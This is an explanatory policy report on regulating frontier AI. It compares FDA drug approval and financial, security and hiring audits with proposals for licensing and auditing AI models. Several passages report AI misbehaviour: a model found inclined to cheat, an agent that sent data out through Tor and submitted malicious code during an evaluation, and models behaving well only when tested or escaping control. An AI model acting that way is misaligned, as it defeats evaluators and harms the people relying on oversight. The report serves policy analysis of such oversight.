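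OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models before release and found that Sol and one of the others could identify software vulnerabilities and produce pieces of attacks. It treated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, one step below its top category in cybersecurity, and added corresponding safeguards. METR's evaluation of Sol produced no reliable time horizon, but it did show customers that the model was inclined to cheat, which may matter more to them than a time horizon would have. Such findings protect the public only if someone has the legal power to act on them.

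Testers can also repeat an evaluation after release. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers, and they publish scores on a public leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 percent for consistency, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74 percent. A police force could likewise repeat a test on its old witness statements each time its supplier changed the model, to check whether the new version left out more facts.

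Recognition is harder to overcome, but the experiment on o3 suggests one approach. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's information about what the grader preferred and observed the difference, so they did not have to hide the preference. This requires retraining the model, so an outside tester would need published weights or the developer's help.

Monitoring can catch some of what a test misses, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what the model does in use, whereas a car maker learns much less about a car after it is sold. But monitoring has to work quickly enough to prevent harm. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, but the agent had already submitted its malicious code to the open-source project. AISI is now building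 monitoring that can block such actions during an evaluation, along with tighter limits on internet access.

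## Drug approval: licensing models before release

Most bodies that test AI models cannot keep a dangerous one off the market, but the FDA has that power over medicines. A company must test a new drug and may not sell it in the United States until the agency has reviewed the results and approved it.

### How a drug reaches patients

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug, so officials know about the trials from the start. In phase I, doctors usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to learn how toxic it is. In phase II, they give it to patients, typically a few hundred at most, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase III trials often involve thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

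The company then sends the FDA a large application with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated condition, and the FDA can refuse approval without showing that the drug is dangerous. The drug stays off the market if the evidence is weak or the agency has not yet decided.

After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. This oversight is weaker than the review before approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. Companies have much less incentive to finish a trial once they can already sell the drug.

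The FDA did not always have the power to block drugs before sale. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, although vaccines had required something like approval before sale since 1902. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, and no law had required the company to check that it was safe. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale, but they could go ahead if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

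In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more data, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Elsewhere, women who had taken it in pregnancy gave birth to thousands of babies with malformed limbs. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, which ended automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug worked. Thalidomide's failure was one of safety, but the best-known result was the effectiveness requirement, because Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years investigating overpriced and useless drugs and the disaster gave him the votes he needed.

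Carpenter and Ezell stress that crises only partly explain how FDA drug approval developed. Pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials, especially in cancer research, had to advance before the FDA could demand reliable evidence.

### Calls for an "FDA for AI"

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the same analysis, traces the comparison to Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" some years before ChatGPT. The comparison reached Congress in May 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, recommended to senators an FDA-like regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit". At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a new agency to license the most capable models.

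Two days later, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a federal commission to oversee digital platforms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed licensing modelled directly on the FDA, under the slogan "safe before sale", and Microsoft also put forward a licensing plan. The US government's AI advisory committee wanted to copy only the FDA's system for reporting side effects. Libertarian writers attacked the whole idea almost at once, arguing that lawsuits, intellectual property law and self-regulation could deal with the harms.

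### What approval regulation requires

Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, thought this debate relied on "vague metaphors". They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test something before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the testing and the decision are necessary. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report certain test results, but no official could refuse a model because of them. The EU AI Act's conformity assessments come before sale, but usually no regulator studies the evidence and decides whether the sale may go ahead.

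The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Regulators need test results to make their decision, so they have a reason to specify how firms should test, and firms have a reason to comply. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. The experiments cost far more than the decision itself. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has to keep the agency's trust for its next application. The same incentive would probably work on AI developers, who depend on a steady supply of new models.

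Carpenter and Ezell examine what drug approval depends on and find that frontier AI lacks much of it. They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval have outweighed its drawbacks.

The first difficulty in licensing AI models is defining what is being approved. A molecule or a hip implant stays the same, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who received it. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it, connects it to tools or builds software around it that lets it act by itself. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs its own approval, whether a new model almost identical to an approved one needs approval at all, and how far an accident with one version counts as evidence about the others. There is no agreed measure of a model's risk to settle these questions, and critics have found existing legal definitions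 both too broad and too narrow.

Developing an AI model is also more hazardous than developing a drug. Most failed drugs are shelved and few people would want to steal one, but a thief could run an abandoned AI model as easily as its developer could, and a rival might build something similar. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval earlier, for a large training run or even for operating a large data centre.

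Regulators also need to know what to test for. Many drugs put strain on the liver, so toxicologists know to look for liver damage, how to measure it and what it usually leads to. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because nobody can list all the possible events. They also mention what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, is limited by what the testers can imagine. Before 2008, regulators' stress tests of American mortgage institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A sensible agency would consider both the danger and how people would respond to it, and Carpenter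 and Ezell do not conclude that regulators should apply the strictest rule whenever someone can describe a way the world could end.

Harm from an AI model may also spread across borders, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, in countries where it is sold. People can copy a model's weights and use them anywhere, and an attack carried out with them can reach other countries. A country's approval of models therefore protects its people less than its approval of drugs does, and Carpenter and Ezell consider common international rules far more important for AI than for medicine.

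The FDA gets a lot of help from other institutions. Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments, which exist largely because of regulation and help the company and the agency understand each other. Insurers generally will not pay for products that are not on their lists, which makes unapproved drugs hard to sell. Doctors decide who gets a prescription. In AI, the companies that deploy a model often did not build it and may lack the expertise and inside information to test it. Regulators may not know that a model exists. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice and report it, but this gets harder as developers learn to train capable models with less.

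Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest of these obstacles. The lack of indicators has looked more serious since 2024. They cited work suggesting that training might teach models to behave well only during tests, and the o3 experiments have strengthened that worry. Enforcement is more mixed, because the leading developers are still few and well known, but EU officials had to learn of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post.

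### What could carry over

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and for three decades officials could remove drugs from sale but could not review them beforehand. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports, and learn which test results are associated with later problems. In his draft, Carpenter adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make them less risky to try.

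The first country to adopt strict rules does not necessarily lose out. European drug regulators long accepted weaker trials than their American counterparts did, and took summaries instead of full data. They later moved towards American practice, and many observers now consider them the stricter of the two. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the drawback of learning gradually, which is that some AI disasters might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

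*Lessons from the FDA for AI*, published in 2024 by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, values the FDA partly for making companies produce information they would not otherwise gather. It also argues that regulators should test whether an AI product works, as well as whether it is safe. Safety and effectiveness are hard to judge separately. Oncologists accept a toxic drug if it shrinks tumours, and nobody may sell a harmless sugar pill as a cure for cancer. If a summarising tool for police saves no time once officers have checked its work, even a small risk of leaving out a vital fact is too much. Testing whether products work would partly answer Anton Leicht's complaint that product rules look at harms and ignore benefits, though only for benefits that someone can measure in a trial.

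### A phase II trial of a model

A drug trial is designed around a condition. If the law required a phase II trial for a general-purpose model, the developer would therefore first have to choose a use, such as helping adults decide how urgently they need medical care.

Researchers could recruit 400 adults and give each a written description of an illness, so that nobody is in danger. Half would consult the model and half would consult whatever they normally use. Doctors would agree beforehand whether each case calls for an ambulance, an appointment or a day in bed. If 124 of the 200 people using the model chose correctly, compared with 100 of the other 200, the model would have raised the share of correct choices by 12 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true improvement would probably be between about 2 and 22 points. This would be respectable evidence for running a larger trial.

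The trial is less informative about rare mistakes. Even if none of the 200 people with the model stays in bed when the case calls for an ambulance, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, or 15,000 people among a million users. If 3,000 participants used the model and none made this mistake, the upper limit would fall to 0.1 percent, or 1,000 people in a million. Many drugs never reach a million patients, but a popular model could reach a million users quickly. The developer might also replace the model before the larger trial ended.

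None of this would show whether the model writes sound contracts or secure code. Testing twenty uses would take twenty trials and, at 400 people each, 8,000 participants. The problem exists in a milder form in drug law, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA never considered, known as off-label use. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model would be off-label, usually without a doctor or other professional to judge whether it was wise.

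Testing for the dangers that led people to propose licensing requires a different kind of trial. To learn whether a model helps people attack computers, researchers could give it to half of a group of amateurs and count how many in each half break into a practice network. The volunteers in such a trial are not the people at risk, and the count is only a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. The FDA often accepts surrogates, such as tumour growth in place of survival, and experts still disagree about how well some of them predict the outcomes they replace, even with records of many patients. AI researchers have far less evidence about how success on a practice network relates to real damage.

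If the concern is what a model does by itself, the model corresponds to the patient in a drug trial. Testers can run it thousands of times, but every run uses the same weights, so the trial resembles giving thousands of doses to one person. Drug researchers also hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so that patients' expectations don't affect the results, but testers cannot be sure that a model won't detect that it is in a trial.

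An agency could approve a model for a particular use on much the same kind of evidence as it would a drug, but it could not approve one for every use. At most, it could check for a short list of known dangers before release and rely on monitoring for the rest.

### The United States in December 2026

The US government has so far put one danger on its list, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

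The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two choose together. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to strengthen their defences. The 30 days run only until the partners get access, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

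Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his concern that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts included a request for 90 days of access. It is unclear how much the text changed after the postponement, because *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed version as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

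On 3 August the White House said it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a case for keeping a cyber benchmark secret, since publishing it would show attackers which skills matter and help developers train for the test. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. FDA reviewers also handle trade secrets, but the agency publishes the rules drug companies have to meet.

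Congress has moved towards mandatory rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government this power, in a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. In a coalition letter two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies such as Consumer Reports asked senators to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally", which goes beyond a check at release.

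On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government authorises to check developers, would do much of the examining. States could keep stricter laws. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors should work inside every AI company.

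Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version, since revised by its sponsor, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The government would bear the burden of proof, as it did with drugs in 1906.

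| | What the company must do first | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1906 Act | Nothing | The drug stays on sale |
| Drugs, 1938 Act | Submit evidence of safety | The company may sell after a waiting period |
| Drugs, since 1962 | Prove safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market |
| AI, June 2026 order | Nothing, but may offer early access | The developer may release the model |
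| AI, FRONTIER Act (July version) | Meet the duties for its tier | The developer may release the model |
| AI, MONITOR Act | Obtain approval | The model stays unreleased |

Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The June order supports only part of this claim. It provides for the government to look at the model and have a say in who gets it first, but gives nobody the power to refuse a release. The White House also did not present its September accord with AI companies as licensing. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

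If officials do decide which models come out, they probably do it by informal agreement. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret safety measures and companies' efforts to keep federal contracts, and reports that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". A developer that hopes to sell to the government might well wait for approval that no law requires. In that case, the MONITOR Act would change the legal position considerably, even if it changed the usual outcome very little, because a developer could no longer choose to release a model without approval.

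### Arguments over licensing

The most common objection to licensing is Trump's worry that it would be a "blocker". During each month of review, people cannot use a better model, and foreign developers keep working. Drug approval has a known bias in this respect: an agency may become too cautious because officials who approve a harmful drug face public anger, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed one seldom know it.

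Supporters can reply that developers already test models before release, so a review run alongside those tests need not add much time. Delay can also be useful in itself, which is the premise behind the head start that trusted partners get under the June order. But if a licence applied only to release, the company could still use the model in its own research while it waited. Licensing would therefore slow technical progress less than critics suggest, but it would also offer less protection, which is why ARI and its allies want checks before internal deployment.

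Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to dismiss. The May postponement reportedly followed calls to the president from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it even harder, legally, to block a dangerous model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

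All of this happened without a licensing agency, so companies can influence voluntary rules and draft laws too. Capture could do more harm under licensing, because a captured agency could officially approve a dangerous model. The best defence is to divide the work between bodies and publish the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for having the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners that the order lacks.

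Licensing also tends to favour large companies. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar model and double the cost of a $20 million one. The usual answer is to exempt smaller models, which works while the most dangerous abilities require enormous training runs. It works less well once cheaper models gain those abilities, because the agency must then either license many small developers or let dangerous models through. In medicine, a small laboratory that discovers a drug can leave the application to a bigger partner, which keeps small inventors in business but leaves large firms in control of the market. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, which would give the regulator a reason to tolerate concentration.

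Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for licensing. Approval has its clearest advantage over a later recall here, because a government can refuse permission before a domestic developer publishes the weights. But a user may remove the safeguards from an approved model the next day, and a developer in another country can publish without that government's permission. Drug regulators have similar trouble with people who grow their own cannabis, but most patients want to see a doctor and have an insurer pay, while people who download a model need neither a doctor nor an insurer.

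Carpenter and Ezell propose international agreement, along with reports from data centre operators about large training runs. Other governments might adopt American rules, as Europe did with drugs, though that took decades. Until they do, an American refusal to license a model would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. Hospitals and power companies could use the delay to repair their systems, but only if someone told them which weaknesses the model could find.

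## Financial and security audits

A licensing agency has to judge every model itself, and most governments lack the staff for that. In an audit, a private examiner compares a company's claims or practices with a stated standard and reports the findings to outsiders. Auditors have long done this for company accounts and, more recently, for data security. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies turned to auditors to examine frontier models too.

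### What an auditor establishes

Suppose a furniture maker reports that its 8,000 customers owe it $40 million. The auditor decides that an error of $2 million could change an investor's mind, a threshold accountants call materiality. She has a computer pick 60 of the 40 million dollars at random, so that large debts are more likely to be chosen than small ones, and writes to the customers who owe those dollars. If all 60 debts are genuine, she can be about 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the total, or $2 million, is false. She also watches staff count the sofas in the warehouse.

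At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's position on the last day of its financial year, under the applicable accounting rules. She has not looked at most of the transactions, and her opinion does not cover the quality of the company's sofas or the competence of its managers.

Software companies often commission a security audit called SOC 2, which uses criteria written by the American accountants' professional body. The criteria are broad, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. A payroll company might promise to cut off departing employees' access within 24 hours. The auditor would pick, say, 25 of the 140 people who left during the year and compare the date each one left with the date their account closed. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a "Type 2" report covers how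 they worked over some months. Customers learn that the company did what it had promised, but an intruder may still break in through a weakness that none of the controls addressed.

Financial and security auditors both have a written standard, a complete list to sample from, and a date or period that their findings cover. Each of these is harder to find for a frontier model.

### What the standard would be

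Frontier models have no equivalent of accounting rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors instead draw on the company's own claims and safety policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practice. How well this works depends on the claim. The examples below are hypothetical.

| A developer's claim | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|
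| No more than 50 employees can copy the model's weights | Access records and the staff list |
| We tested the model's hacking abilities before our engineers began using it | Dates of the tests and of first internal use |
| The safety committee approved the release | Minutes, and interviews with the members |
| The model gives no serious help to someone making a pathogen | Evaluation results, with no agreed pass mark |
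| The model does not try to escape its developer's control | Evaluations and monitoring records, with no settled method |

The first three claims concern the company's process, and checking them is work an accountant would recognise. The last two concern the model's behaviour, and auditing them has all the difficulties of laboratory testing. A company can pass a process audit and still release a dangerous model, much as the FDA found in its Pre-Cert pilot that a careful company could make a device that needed its own review. Process audits also let the company set its own standard. A developer that promises little can pass easily, and one that breaks a promise can rewrite its policy before the next audit.

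Sampling is also difficult, because nobody can list everything that people will ask a model to do, as a ledger lists every debt. An auditor could sample the developer's records of past conversations, but those wouldn't cover future uses. The sample would also have to be very large. The furniture maker's auditor can tolerate some errors, since a false debt of $5 does not matter to an investor, but a single conversation that helps someone release a pathogen could matter enormously. To be 95 percent confident that such conversations make up fewer than one in a million, the model's auditor would have to check about three million and find none. Another AI model could read them, but somebody would then have to audit that model too.

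Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies do not make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its developers. She would rather have outside groups investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outsiders could judge the investigators' competence.

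Her objection is persuasive for the last two rows of the table but less so for the first three. Security auditors have been checking access lists for years, and protecting a model's weights from theft does not depend on scientists agreeing how to measure the model's intentions.

### Who pays the auditor

Even with a clear standard and a reliable instrument, an auditor might not report what she finds. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants there had to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

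The sample had 473 plants. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

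Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). When independent technicians measured the same chimneys, they found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the measurements were honest. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

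The new rules came as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from the effects of random assignment and repeat measurements. It also took place where a regulator could punish a plant that failed. Even so, the gap between 7 and 59 percent is hard to explain by incompetence. AI developers would have the same reason as the plants to choose a lenient examiner.

The repeat measurements worked because any honest technician would get roughly the same reading from a given chimney. Parts of an AI audit could be repeated in the same way, with a second team running the same evaluation on the same weights and comparing scores, or checking the same access records. It would be harder to repeat a judgement about whether a company's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) is convincing, because two honest experts may disagree.

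Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but governments restrict the relationship. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing its debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

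### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars an employer from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor must compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30 percent and 24 percent. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an impact ratio of 0.8. She does the same for race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although candidates might then sue under discrimination law.

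*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. Many may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law doesn't apply or the employer is ignoring it. An employer with a bad result can also give its recruiters slightly more discretion and conclude that it no longer needs to publish.

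The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about automated hiring. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

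Hiring tools should have been an easy case for algorithm audits, because each tool has one purpose and the audit involves little more than division. Most of the trouble came from coverage and enforcement, not measurement. Employers controlled whether the law applied to them, and the city relied on complaints from candidates who had no way to know that a tool had screened them. A law for frontier models could avoid the uncertainty about who is covered, because few companies train such models and most are well known. It would still need an official to read the audits and notice when one is missing.

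### The turn to audits in 2026

The January proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, since harm can come from stolen weights, poor decisions or a model used only internally. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or might audit them, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have a professional interest in auditing as well as experience of it.

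The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an outsider should conclude from them. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, take fewer statements on trust and look at risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

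The distinction is useful because "audited" could otherwise mean almost anything. It also shows that a developer determined to mislead its auditor could probably do so at the levels now available. Financial auditors can be misled too, but less easily, because they can check what managers tell them by writing to the company's bank and customers. Few outsiders could confirm a frontier developer's claims in this way. Its cloud provider might confirm how much computing power it used, but not what the developer learned from using it.

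The proposal also deals with audits that go out of date. A furniture maker's December accounts are still an accurate record of that month when an investor reads them in March, but findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer may have changed the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically once those conditions no longer hold. They would check things that change slowly, such as governance, at regular intervals, conduct reviews after a release or serious incident, and use continuous automated monitoring for the rest.

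The US government has moved ahead with fewer details. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. The companies' four commitments had no dates until they met a government task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

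The accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that it carries no penalties for missing the deadlines. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since each company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would check it against. Companies might use that month to let the auditor help shape the standards. But each company will write its own standards and choose its own auditor, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial reporting by listed companies, so he knows how extensively the law normally governs auditors.

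Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July with support from Democrats. They drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The act would impose legal duties that rise with the size of the developer and include independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It would identify the companies it covers partly by how much they spend on AI research and development. This test is harder to evade than New York City's definition because a company cannot easily deny spending several billion dollars.

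The sponsors also want national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules. California's SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier models, does not require an outside audit. An earlier version would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in September 2025. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies: companies design their own practices and disclose the results, and government bodies can verify them. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025 also relies on disclosure and does not require an audit.

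Independent verification organisations, the private examiners in the MONITOR Act, could also work without compulsory licensing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a version that would be voluntary for developers. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. The government could authorise several of these organisations, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

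Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that competition would let people find out which methods work. But competition can also reward leniency. If developers may choose their verifier, the strictest one may lose its customers, and a victim could lose the right to sue because the most lenient one issued a certificate. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. The Gujarat results suggest two safeguards, having the government assign the verifier and repeating a sample of its checks.

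### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what a competent outsider can learn inside a frontier developer without legal powers. Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees had gained access to them, which an examiner who waited for a public launch could not have seen.

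Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had not asked to try them.

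METR's central estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

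A financial auditor would not sign accounts with a range like this. But METR was estimating something that nobody has an established way to measure, rather than checking a number against a rule. This is much closer to the kind of investigation Cotra recommends.

Part of METR's review resembled an ordinary audit, because it compared a public statement with private records. This took no new science, but outsiders without access to the records could not have done it. Brinsa reports that the risk report Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version, which METR could also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested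 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

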